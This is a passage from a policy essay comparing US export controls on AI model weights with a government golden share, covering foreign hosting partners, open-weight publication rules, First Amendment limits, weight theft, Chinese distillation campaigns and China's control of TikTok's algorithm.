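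The export rule's advantage also lasts only as long as the government keeps the rule. In September 2025, BIS extended its license requirements for blacklisted companies to their affiliates, which stopped the companies from using subsidiaries to get around the blacklist. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade deal with China, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025). BIS has since removed the controls on weights. A president can give up a golden share too, but the company cannot remove it from the charter without the government's agreement. As the law stands in December 2026, a well-drafted share would therefore bind the example company and its subsidiaries more firmly than any existing export rule, though BIS could change that within hours by sending the company a letter.

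## Foreign partners, hosts and customers

The example company's hosting partner in the United Arab Emirates is outside the corporate group and never agreed to the company's charter. If the US government wants a say in what the partner does with Model A, it needs either a law that binds the partner directly or a promise the example company has obtained from the partner.

### A control that travels with the file

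US export law binds whoever holds the controlled item. If BIS had licensed the example company in 2025 to send Model A to the partner, the partner would have needed another license to copy the file to a data center in Saudi Arabia (a reexport) or to give it to a bank in Abu Dhabi (an in-country transfer). The bank would then have been under the same restrictions, even if it did not know of the example company.

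BIS can also attach conditions to a license. The exporter must pass them on in writing to the parties they concern, and each party is responsible for those that apply to it. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, under such conditions. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). Cloud companies that receive the chips must also promise not to transfer model weights trained on them, National Law Review reports.

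BIS has punished foreign companies for breaking rules of this kind. In June 2026, the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for selling about $72 million of sensors and car software to Huawei, a blacklisted Chinese company, without a license. Bosch had produced and shipped the goods from outside the United States, but a foreign direct product rule made them subject to the EAR. In February 2026, the American company Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252 million for shipping chipmaking machines to Korea for assembly and then on to a blacklisted company in China.

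The Bosch case shows how far the law reaches, but it is weaker evidence about enforcement. Bosch's sales to Huawei had gone on for four years, and the company reported them itself. It also had good reason to settle because it has a large American business. A host that copied a file to another server would leave far less of a trail than a company shipping sensors.

Because BIS removed the list entry for weights in November, the example company could send Model A to the partner without a license. The file would still be subject to the EAR, probably as EAR99, so the partner would need permission to pass it to Huawei or to a customer in Iran. BIS could also restrict the partner's copy, but it would have to send an is-informed letter to the partner, because such a letter binds the company that receives it.

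### Passing the terms on by contract

A golden share binds the company but not its foreign partner. If the example company needs consent to place weights abroad, the government can refuse, or it can consent only if the hosting contract includes certain terms. These might require the partner to keep Model A on named servers, admit auditors, delete the weights on request and demand the same promises from anyone else who receives a copy. The Pentagon similarly requires contractors to copy security clauses into their subcontracts.

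A contract can set security terms for a foreign partner without a golden share. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the deal included a binding security agreement that the companies had drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties against G42 through arbitration in London.

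Contracts are weaker than export controls when a file passes through several parties. If the hosting partner gave Model A to the Abu Dhabi bank without asking the bank for any promises, the example company could sue the partner but would have no contract with the bank. The government could not sue the partner unless the contract gave it that right. The example company might also prefer not to sue a valuable customer, so the charter would need to require it to enforce the terms.

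A contract can cover matters that export law does not. For instance, it can require the partner to give American customers priority when computing power is short, or to return the model weights if the partner changes owners.

### Two hosts in the same city

Under the 2025 rule, two hosts on the same street in Abu Dhabi could get opposite results because they had different owners. The table compares these results with those under the golden share clause on weights suggested earlier.

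| Who would hold a copy of Model A | 2025 rule | Golden share with the weights clause |
|---|---|---|
| The Emirati partner, in Abu Dhabi | License needed, denial presumed | Consent needed |
| An American cloud company, in Abu Dhabi | No license needed under AIA, if storage is secure enough | Consent needed |
| An Emirati-owned cloud company, in Virginia | No license needed while the file stays in the United States | Consent needed |

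Emirati law applies in both Abu Dhabi buildings, and the same police could enter either. The rule's preference for the American host makes sense only if the main danger comes from whoever controls the host. American courts can also reach the American company's owners and assets, which makes a breach easier to punish.

The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2025 that one company may own a data center while others guard it, own the computers or operate them. For the data centers it approved, it required both the owner and the operator of the computers to have authorization. The exception for weights depended on which company obtained them, so an American cloud company could probably have used it while renting space from an Emirati landlord, as long as the landlord had no access to the weights.

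Encryption helps less with hosting a model abroad than with storing it there. Under a general EAR provision, storing technology abroad does not count as an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption and the servers are not in Russia or an embargoed country. But the partner's machines would have to decrypt Model A to run it. Some chips can hide data from the machine's operator while processing it, but BIS has not ruled on whether that would be enough to keep hosting from counting as an export.

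BIS has since eased its chip controls on the Emirates. In July 2026, it let the Emirati government and certain approved companies receive advanced chips without a license, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). American AI companies on an approved list can also receive them there. Two Emirati AI companies qualified too, but they must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their status. With these two companies, the US government is using access to chips to bring foreign partners under American jurisdiction, which serves retention more than denial.

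### Red flag 28: training for a foreign-owned customer

An American cloud provider can train a model in Virginia for the American subsidiary of an Emirati company and give it the finished weights without exporting anything. The weights leave the country only if the subsidiary then sends them to its parent.

BIS tried to make cloud providers watch for customers exporting the models they train. Its "Know Your Customer" guidance lists red flags, or warning signs that a company should look into before a transaction. The AI Diffusion Rule added red flag 28, which applied when a provider supplied computing power to help train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 and the customer had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed partner countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer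 to get one.

The red flag made it harder for the provider to claim ignorance if the weights were later exported without a license, but it did not prohibit the training. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that under the EAR, a company's "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

Foreign data centers had a stricter duty. A company that received advanced chips under exception AIA had to certify that it would not let customers from outside the listed countries use them to train such a model without BIS's permission. A data center in London would therefore have had to turn away the Emirati customer, while a provider in Virginia only had to ask it a question. BIS did not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that a model trained in Virginia starts out in the United States.

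Asking customers whether they plan to export a model is a fairly weak safeguard, because a customer can honestly say no and change its mind a year later. A provider can estimate the number of training operations from the chips and hours it bills for, but it often cannot see what the customer is training. Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, red flag 28 no longer covers any model.

### Deals in which no file moves

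A foreign partner can gain a lot of control over a model without receiving a copy. Suppose the example company sells an Emirati company the exclusive right to use Model A for designing drugs. The model stays in Virginia, and the Emirati company uses it through an API, which the 2025 rule did not restrict. American drug companies could no longer use the model for their own research, and no export official would have to approve the deal. The government could block it with a golden share if the charter required government consent for exclusive licenses. Developers do grant such licenses. In 2020, Microsoft announced that it had an exclusive license to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model.

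In a joint venture, the decision on an export license can come after both sides have made commitments. The example company might set up a company in Abu Dhabi with a local partner and promise the venture its next three models. Under a rule like the 2025 one, BIS would have no say until the first file was due to be exported. By then the partner might have built a data center, and the example company might owe it a large sum for failing to deliver. A careful contract would make delivery conditional on a license, but officials would still be under pressure to approve one. A government with a golden share could require its consent before anybody signed.

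Foreign investors can also negotiate special rights. A fund might buy 8 percent of the example company and negotiate for a board observer, early access to new models and a promise that the company will build a large data center in the fund's country. CFIUS can review some such minority investments if the American business deals in, for example, critical technologies or sensitive personal data.

The repeal of ECCN 4E091 also removed one ground on which CFIUS could review a small stake in a developer. The critical technologies that CFIUS considers include items BIS controls for regional stability, the reason BIS gave for controlling weights. CFIUS probably has another ground, because most large developers hold personal data on more than a million people. A charter clause on special rights for foreign investors would not depend on either ground.

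### The control on partners now in force

The BIS rule of November 2026, which would make it hard for a hypothetical Chinese-owned company to rent chips abroad, also restricts foreign data centers. It limits computing power for companies headquartered in Macau or any D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there, to a total processing performance of 12,000,000, or about 760 Nvidia H100s. BIS adds up the chips at one site, or at several linked sites that share work.

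That many chips, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule restricts much more than the training of leading models. A Chinese company that rented a thousand H100s in Paris just to run an existing model would exceed the limit.

If the Paris data center already has its chips and starts renting them to the Chinese company next year, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay where they are. The operator then needs a license even if another company imported the hardware, and WilmerHale notes that data centers run by American companies are not exempt. Centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue.

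Suppliers must warn buyers about the limit, and BIS expects them to keep records of how each foreign data center checks who owns its customers. If a center cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

The rule can affect AI models indirectly because it also covers computing power for customers that train or provide models for companies from the restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The hosting partner might therefore need a license to run Model A on more than 760 H100s for the example company's Chinese customers, but not simply to hold a copy of Model A. The rule limits which customers the partner can serve, so it is aimed at denial and does nothing for retention.

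Its legal basis is open to challenge. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power, but the act has not become law. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule on chips already prohibited renting this computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this position as retroactive, since the 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" in China without explicitly mentioning rented computing power. A data center that relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud services would have a reasonable complaint.

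### Allies and the fear of a cutoff

A partner that depends on an American model also has to consider whether the US government might cut off access, as it did in June 2026. At a G7 lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned about the United States turning off "the switch". He argued that this would hurt American developers as well as their foreign customers, because the companies could lose value if their service became unreliable. Newsday (2026) reports that he also forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself.

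At the end of the summit, Macron said governments had to keep the most advanced models away from authoritarian regimes, but "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies" (Macron, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). He proposed that a group of democracies agree on common standards. He also discussed giving foreign users access through "trusted partners," according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Nine days later, Lutnick approved only American partners for Mythos 5.

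The French AI and Digital Council called the June order the "materialisation of the 'kill switch'" that Europeans had often warned about. It noted that Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an order from the Trump administration. The council thought a large or lasting cutoff of ordinary services such as office software was unlikely, so its concern was mainly about advanced AI.

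It is hard to say how much business the fear has cost American developers. By mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, according to National Law Review. But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, Chinese models are cheaper, and their share had been growing long before June.

Partners also have few alternatives. The same article puts the combined American and Chinese share of computing power for the most advanced AI at roughly 90 percent, and names France's Mistral as the only developer from another country that observers consistently describe as close to the leaders. Many national AI projects build on American or Chinese models.

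A sensible foreign customer would therefore probably keep using American models and hold a downloadable one in reserve. Each customer that does this weakens the next American cutoff, because it can switch to a model that Washington cannot turn off. If the downloadable model is Chinese, the United States has also helped its main rival find customers. This is a serious drawback of denying foreigners access, but its size depends on how often the government does so, and one three-week interruption may not change many contracts.

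### Would a golden share raise the same fear?

Customers that only use an API should find a golden share with a short list of reserved matters less worrying than export law. The consent right lets the government block the steps on that list, but not order the company to cut off its foreign customers, as the June order required Anthropic to do.

A hosting partner would be at greater risk because it would need a new copy each time the example company released a better model. If each copy required consent, the government could block new copies without interrupting existing service, and the partner's data center would slowly become less useful. The example company could partly protect the partner by asking the government at the start for consent to a whole series of models.

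Informal pressure is harder to limit. The government could ask the company to drop a particular foreign customer in return for consent, but it could also apply this kind of pressure without a share. OpenAI reportedly accepted government approval rights over certain customers in June 2026, when the government held no share in it. The charter could bar the holder from asking the company to suspend or refuse a customer, though outsiders could not easily check whether the holder complied.

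Some foreign customers may want a copy of the model in case they lose access to the service. Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes have an independent agent hold the code and release it if the supplier fails. A French ministry could ask for the same arrangement for Model A, with a Dutch agent releasing the weights if the US government cut off the service. The holder of a golden share with a weights clause could refuse to let the example company send the agent a copy. Under export law in December 2026, the copy could go to the Netherlands without a license, but it would remain subject to the EAR, and BIS could forbid the release by writing to the agent. The ministry would then need the Dutch government to order the agent to hand over the weights, much as France ordered Dresser's subsidiary to deliver its compressors in 1982.

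## Open releases, stolen weights and distillation

If an open-weight model is good enough, a French ministry that wants a model Washington cannot switch off can download the weights without American approval, and does not need a Dutch agent to hold a copy. A government could still try to stop a developer from publishing its weights, because the developer has to decide to release them. Thieves and companies that copy a model by training on its answers act without anyone's permission.

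### What counts as published

The AI Diffusion Rule did not control published weights because the EAR exclude almost all published material. Under section 734.7, technology or software falls outside the regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Posting a file on a public website is enough. A developer that sends weights only to approved researchers, who promise not to pass them on, has not published them.

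As exceptions, the section keeps under the EAR some published encryption software and files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS could therefore have written a similar exception for the most advanced weights.

The US government chose not to control exports of open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and lacked the closed developers' private algorithms. BIS also said that open weights let small research groups study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, let governments examine the models for risks, and let small companies build products that the large developers lack the expertise to make, including many of the best translation apps. It said officials would keep watching and might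 act if the risks grew.

### Notes 1 and 2

Under Note 1 to ECCN 4E091, the entry did not control the weights of any published model. It also did not control models derived from published ones, for instance by fine-tuning, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2," whichever was higher.

The preamble gives the fixed part of the limit as 2 × 10^25, but the correct figure is the entry's 2.5 × 10^25, because the entry has legal force. National Law Review also uses the higher figure. The lower one was probably a slip, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of the entry's threshold of 10^26. The difference would seldom have mattered, because extra training of between 2 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations could bring a model up to 10^26 only if the published model had already taken at least 7.5 × 10^25.

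Note 2 set the rising threshold, which excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published training methods would need to match the most advanced published model.

Note 2 is not explicit about which operations the 25 percent in Note 1 refers to. National Law Review takes it to mean a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. It could also mean a quarter of the operations needed to match that model, which may be a quite different figure. I use the second reading below because it follows the wording of Note 2 more closely.

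The preamble's description of Note 2 also does not match the note's text. According to the preamble, the note excludes closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open one, with the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department deciding which models those are. But the note compares training operations, not ability. A closed model trained inefficiently with 5 × 10^26 operations could therefore be weaker than an open model and still need a license.

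### Publishing Model B

Suppose the example company had published Model B while the rule was in force, and B was then the most capable published model. Under Note 1, B would no longer have been controlled. Which other models also stopped being controlled would have depended on how many operations an outsider using published methods would need to match B. That number could be more or less than the 2 × 10^26 operations the company used.

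| Operations needed to match B with published methods | Closed models no longer controlled | Model A (3 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^26, because the company trained B wastefully | Those below 1.5 × 10^26 | Still controlled |
| 2 × 10^26, the same as B | Those below 2 × 10^26 | Still controlled |
| 4 × 10^26, because B depended on secret, efficient methods | Those below 4 × 10^26 | No longer controlled |

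The last row is odd because it doesn't fit BIS's reasoning that nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was free. If the company trained A with the same secret methods as B and 50% more operations, A, the closed model, is probably better than B. Yet the company could have sent A's weights to the hosting partner in the United Arab Emirates without a license.

The release would have affected every other developer too. With the threshold at 2 × 10^26, a competitor whose closed model took 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train could have sent its weights to any country that the EAR's other rules allowed.

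Anyone could also have fine-tuned B. The limit on additional training would have been a quarter of 2 × 10^26, or 5 × 10^25, because that is higher than the fixed limit. A Brazilian company could therefore have added 4 × 10^25 operations of its own training and kept the result free of control. If it had added 6 × 10^25 on controlled chips and kept its version closed, the total of 2.6 × 10^26 would have put the model back under the entry. Publishing that version would have freed it from control again.

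Note 2 applied regardless of who had published the strongest model, or in which country. A Chinese developer could have loosened an American export control by putting its own weights online. This makes sense if the aim is to deny others a capability, but it is a strange result for a government that wants to keep its developers' weights at home, because a foreign company's decision would have removed American weights from its control.

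### The Chinese open-weight releases of 2026

Chinese developers released several strong open-weight models in 2026. In the spring, CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, the gap looked more like two months. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI (2026) judged it similar overall to a US model from December 2025, about six months earlier, and similar in hacking ability to one from February, about four months earlier.

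Kimi K3 is harder to rank because its results vary by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did much worse at hacking. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, although it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

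The two governments gave no overall estimate of K3's lag. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and thought it was at least four.

K3 may not have raised the threshold in Note 2, even if it was better than some American closed models. Its size is a poor guide to how many operations its training took, because it activates only 16 of its 896 "experts," or groups of weights, at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Moonshot also says changes in design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor. Efficient published methods reduce the number of operations needed to match a model. If matching K3 took fewer than 10^26 operations, it would not have released any closed models from the controls under Note 2. The preamble's wording would have released all the models weaker than K3. Nobody had to settle this, since BIS was not enforcing the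 rule when K3 came out.

Open models' lag limits what any control over weights can achieve. If they trail by six months, keeping Model A's weights at home delays a foreign adversary from downloading something similar by about half a year. That delay may be worth having, because BIS wanted time to develop safeguards for each generation, and people who defend computer systems can use the time too. But the lag can shrink. In July the British institute found that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

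### A veto on publication

A golden share can stop a company from publishing weights if the charter lists publication as a reserved matter. The Protected Weights clause suggested earlier lists it, but U.S. Steel's charter does not. As with a transfer abroad, the government would have to refuse consent before the weights were published.

The veto would bind only the example company. If the government stopped it from publishing B, the Chinese models would still be online, and another American developer could publish an equally good model the next day. The veto would be worth using only if B were clearly better than every open model, and it would become less useful with each new open release. A sensible charter could borrow the idea behind Note 2 and let the company publish without consent once an equally capable model is available to everyone.

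The government may also not want to refuse. Publishing B would make it impossible to keep the model from China. But the company, its researchers and its taxes would stay in the United States, so the loss to retention would be smaller, consisting of some of the company's sales and the government's power to cut off foreign users. Publication also has a benefit, because foreigners who build on B are not building on Kimi. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release open-weight models for a similar reason.

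### Weights as speech

A law that required a license for publishing weights would raise First Amendment problems. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption programs as sensitive exports, and two academics sued for the right to publish theirs.

Daniel Bernstein was a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley when officials told him he needed a license to publish an encryption program. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favor. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so the license requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. They objected especially to the officials' almost unlimited discretion and the lack of adequate safeguards, such as firm deadlines and court review. The ruling is not binding precedent because the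 court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code but did not strike down the export rules. It sent the case back to the lower court to apply the more lenient test for laws that regulate what something does rather than the ideas it expresses. Under that test, the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it.

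The case for protecting model weights as speech is weaker than the case for source code. People don't write weights and can't read them the way they read a program, and most people who download them just want to run the model. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that even machine-readable code can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs because of what the program did. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and BIS itself counted that research among the benefits of publication.

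*The Open-Weight Paradox* says the protection of code as speech is a real constitutional barrier and calls the problem of published weights "effectively unsolvable." I think this overstates the legal obstacle. The rulings on code leave room to regulate what a file does, and no appeals court has yet decided how they apply to weights. A license rule with clear technical criteria, short deadlines and quick court review would address most of the objections in *Bernstein*, though a private letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic would address hardly any of them. The government would find it harder to show that stopping an American release reduces a real harm when a Chinese model of similar ability is free to download, and its case gets weaker as Chinese models catch up.

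The First Amendment still applies when the government acts as a shareholder, because a president who refuses consent is exercising government power even if the power comes from a share. But the company would have agreed to the veto, and people can agree to limits on their speech. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publishing them.

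That defense depends on how the government got the agreement. Courts do not always let the government make someone give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. If CFIUS had insisted on a publication veto before it approved the foreign buyer's offer, the example company could argue that it had no real choice. The government would answer that the veto dealt with the same security risk that CFIUS was reviewing. I expect the shareholder's veto to survive more easily than a general license rule, if only because a company that has just taken the deal has little reason to sue over it.

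### Theft

A hacker who copies Model A from a server in California and sends it abroad breaks US export law and several criminal laws, but that is unlikely to deter anyone willing to steal it. Export controls and share vetoes can still affect theft indirectly by making the company guard its weights better.

The Diffusion Rule set storage conditions only for copies kept abroad. The example company would have had to meet them for a copy in Abu Dhabi, but the rule did not require the same for the original in California. This is because the government sets export conditions in exchange for permission to send something out, and the original never leaves. A thief, however, can target whichever copy is easiest to steal.

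A government with a golden share could set conditions for every copy of a model's weights, including those at home. A veto alone would not be enough, because poor security is not a decision that a company submits for approval. The government would need a charter or a security agreement, like the one with U.S. Steel, that requires the company to meet a named standard, let outsiders test its defenses and report break-ins quickly. RAND's 2024 study offers a possible standard, with five security levels that run from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. The government's appointed director could ask the board for the test results.

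These duties would apply only to the company in which the government holds a share, and a thief could target a competitor with an equally good model. A law that set security standards for all leading developers would protect more than either export controls or a government share.

If the thief posts Model A online, its status under Section 734.7 depends on whether the file is available to the public without restrictions. The section does not require the owner to have published it. BIS could argue that stolen property is never free of restrictions. If it lost that argument, the leak would have ended export controls on Model A and, through Note 2, perhaps on other companies' models too.

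Governments mostly respond to theft after the event, often with sanctions, which may deter further theft but don't recover the stolen secrets. Google's threat researchers warned in September that hackers were increasingly targeting AI assets, including model weights, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. On October 19, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI technology. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that this was only the second use of the 2022 law on stolen intellectual property, and the first against Chinese entities. China rejected the accusation.

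### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. If the teacher's output includes its reasoning, they can train the student on that reasoning as well as the answers.

Chinese companies have good reason to distil American models because they are short of chips. A former Alibaba engineer explained in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) that an American model can answer a hard question once and the Chinese team can reuse the answer in training as often as it likes. The article reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It notes that distillation is not illegal, that developers elsewhere use it too, and that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power.

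In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so most accounts may not have looked unusual. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

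That month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of their strategy. The companies allegedly reached the American models through cloud providers, shared premium subscriptions and a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations," which hide where requests come from. The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining data this way.

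China denied the charges, and its commerce ministry replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models," as quoted in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

It is hard to tell how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train it. But because of the June order, Fable 5 had been online for only about two and a half weeks in total when Moonshot launched K3 on July 16. Moonshot could hardly have built a model of that size from scratch in that time, but it could have used Fable 5's answers in post-training, the last stage, which refines how a model handles particular tasks. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its architecture, and both accounts could be partly true.

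### What anyone can do about distillation

Neither instrument clearly forbids distillation. The original model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and the June order left unsettled whether an answer to a foreign user is an export. The Diffusion Rule counted a teacher's operations toward its student's total, so a closed student of Model A might have needed a license. But Note 1 exempted the student's weights if its developer published them, so the entry would not have restricted a Chinese company that distilled an American model and published the resulting weights.

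The example company does not decide to be distilled, so the government has no decision to veto with a golden share. A security agreement could require the company to check its customers' identities and report suspicious use, but a distiller, like a thief, can move to another developer's model.

The government has mostly used threats and advice. In July, Commerce officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators, and the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing concrete. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the BIS blacklist. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials from several agencies had already approved adding DeepSeek to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing DeepSeek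 would restrict what companies could export to it but, for the reason just given, would not clearly stop it from querying an American model.

In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek's products off federal civilian computer systems, including tools built on its open-source code. The Steptoe lawyers think this could discourage companies that sell to the government from using DeepSeek's models at all. The order reduces DeepSeek's American market but doesn't make distillation harder.

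The developers' own defenses seem to have had more effect. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such safeguards mainly slow the smaller releases between flagships, which depend on post-training. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that limits on renting chips abroad do more to slow the flagships themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the safeguards and rental limits together could widen the Chinese lag to nine months. The evidence is still thin, since it comes largely from anonymous sources and a few weeks of missed dates.

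The defenses can also hurt honest customers. The three agencies advise developers to watch for accounts that run day and night or use far more than a person could. For suspected distillers, they suggest limiting how deeply the model reasons, varying its answers, or quietly switching the account to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An honest company that runs automated jobs overnight could show much the same usage. If the developer mistook it for a distiller, the company would be paying for worse answers with no way of knowing.

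## China, where the state uses both instruments

The Chinese government is trying to stop its companies' technology from leaving the country. China is the main country with both technology export controls and special state shares in the same industry. When foreign buyers wanted TikTok's US business and Manus, an AI start-up, the government relied on export controls and investment review. There is no public evidence that it used a special share in either case.

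### The 2020 change to the export catalogue

China's Commerce Ministry and Science Ministry keep a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which dates from 2001. Exporters need a license for the restricted technologies.

On August 14, 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, to give up the app's US business. Two weeks later the ministries added 23 items to the restricted part, according to Gulf News. One was "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis," as translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. TikTok's algorithm, which picks the next video from a user's past behavior, fits that description closely. The law firm White & Case called the timing sensitive, though the Commerce Ministry gave general regulatory reasons for the change.

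The new item did not mention TikTok or forbid a sale. Cui Fan, a professor who was not speaking for the government, told the state news agency Xinhua the next day that ByteDance should go through the licensing procedures if it planned to export such technology. In March 2023 the Commerce Ministry said that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and would need a license.

### How ByteDance kept TikTok's algorithm

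A US law of April 2024 required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or see the app banned. It also barred the sold business from cooperating with ByteDance on running a recommendation algorithm. China, meanwhile, claimed the right to refuse export of TikTok's algorithm. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while the two governments negotiated. After talks in Madrid in September 2025, a Chinese official said the two sides had agreed on licensing the algorithm and that China would review the technology export under its own law.

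ByteDance completed the deal in January 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 percent of a new American joint venture. Other new investors hold 5 percent, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1 percent. ByteDance holds 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which a company can count as foreign-controlled under the 2024 law. Americans have a majority on the seven-member board.

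The best available evidence suggests that the joint venture does not own the algorithm. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, found the January announcement unclear on this point, but cites a December memo in which TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, wrote that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee. The companies have not published the license, so outsiders cannot tell how long it lasts, whether ByteDance can end it, or whether it covers later improvements.

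Under the license, the venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data, which presumably requires a working copy. If so, China kept ownership of the technology but let a copy go abroad. Oracle audits the venture's compliance with the security terms, according to Axios' *TikTok signs deal for U.S. unit after yearslong saga* (2025). ByteDance also kept TikTok's American advertising and e-commerce businesses. Fortune (2026) wrote that the arrangement looked a lot like one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

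It is hard to say how much of this outcome the catalogue caused. It gave Beijing a legal claim to approve any transfer, and the final deal avoided selling the algorithm. But ByteDance had a commercial reason to keep the algorithm, because it uses similar technology in Douyin, its Chinese version of TikTok. TikTok had also become part of wider trade talks. Neither government has published an export license for the algorithm, so any conditions Chinese officials set are unknown.

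### The state's 1 percent

In April 2021, a state-owned company bought 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, one of ByteDance's Chinese subsidiaries. Yang and Goh (2021) reported for Reuters that three state bodies own the buyer, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The buyer paid 2 million yuan (about $309,000), according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. At that price the whole subsidiary would be worth about $31 million, while investors valued ByteDance at well over $100 billion, so the state was evidently buying something other than a share of the profits.

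A state investor got a seat on the board of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, and a government official named Wu Shugang took it, according to the South China Morning Post. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the subsidiary's charter gave Wu a say in strategy, investment plans and mergers, and control over content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. ByteDance is private and has not published the full terms. Weibo, a social network listed in New York, has disclosed that a similar state investor could appoint one of the three directors of its own Chinese subsidiary, NDTV reported.

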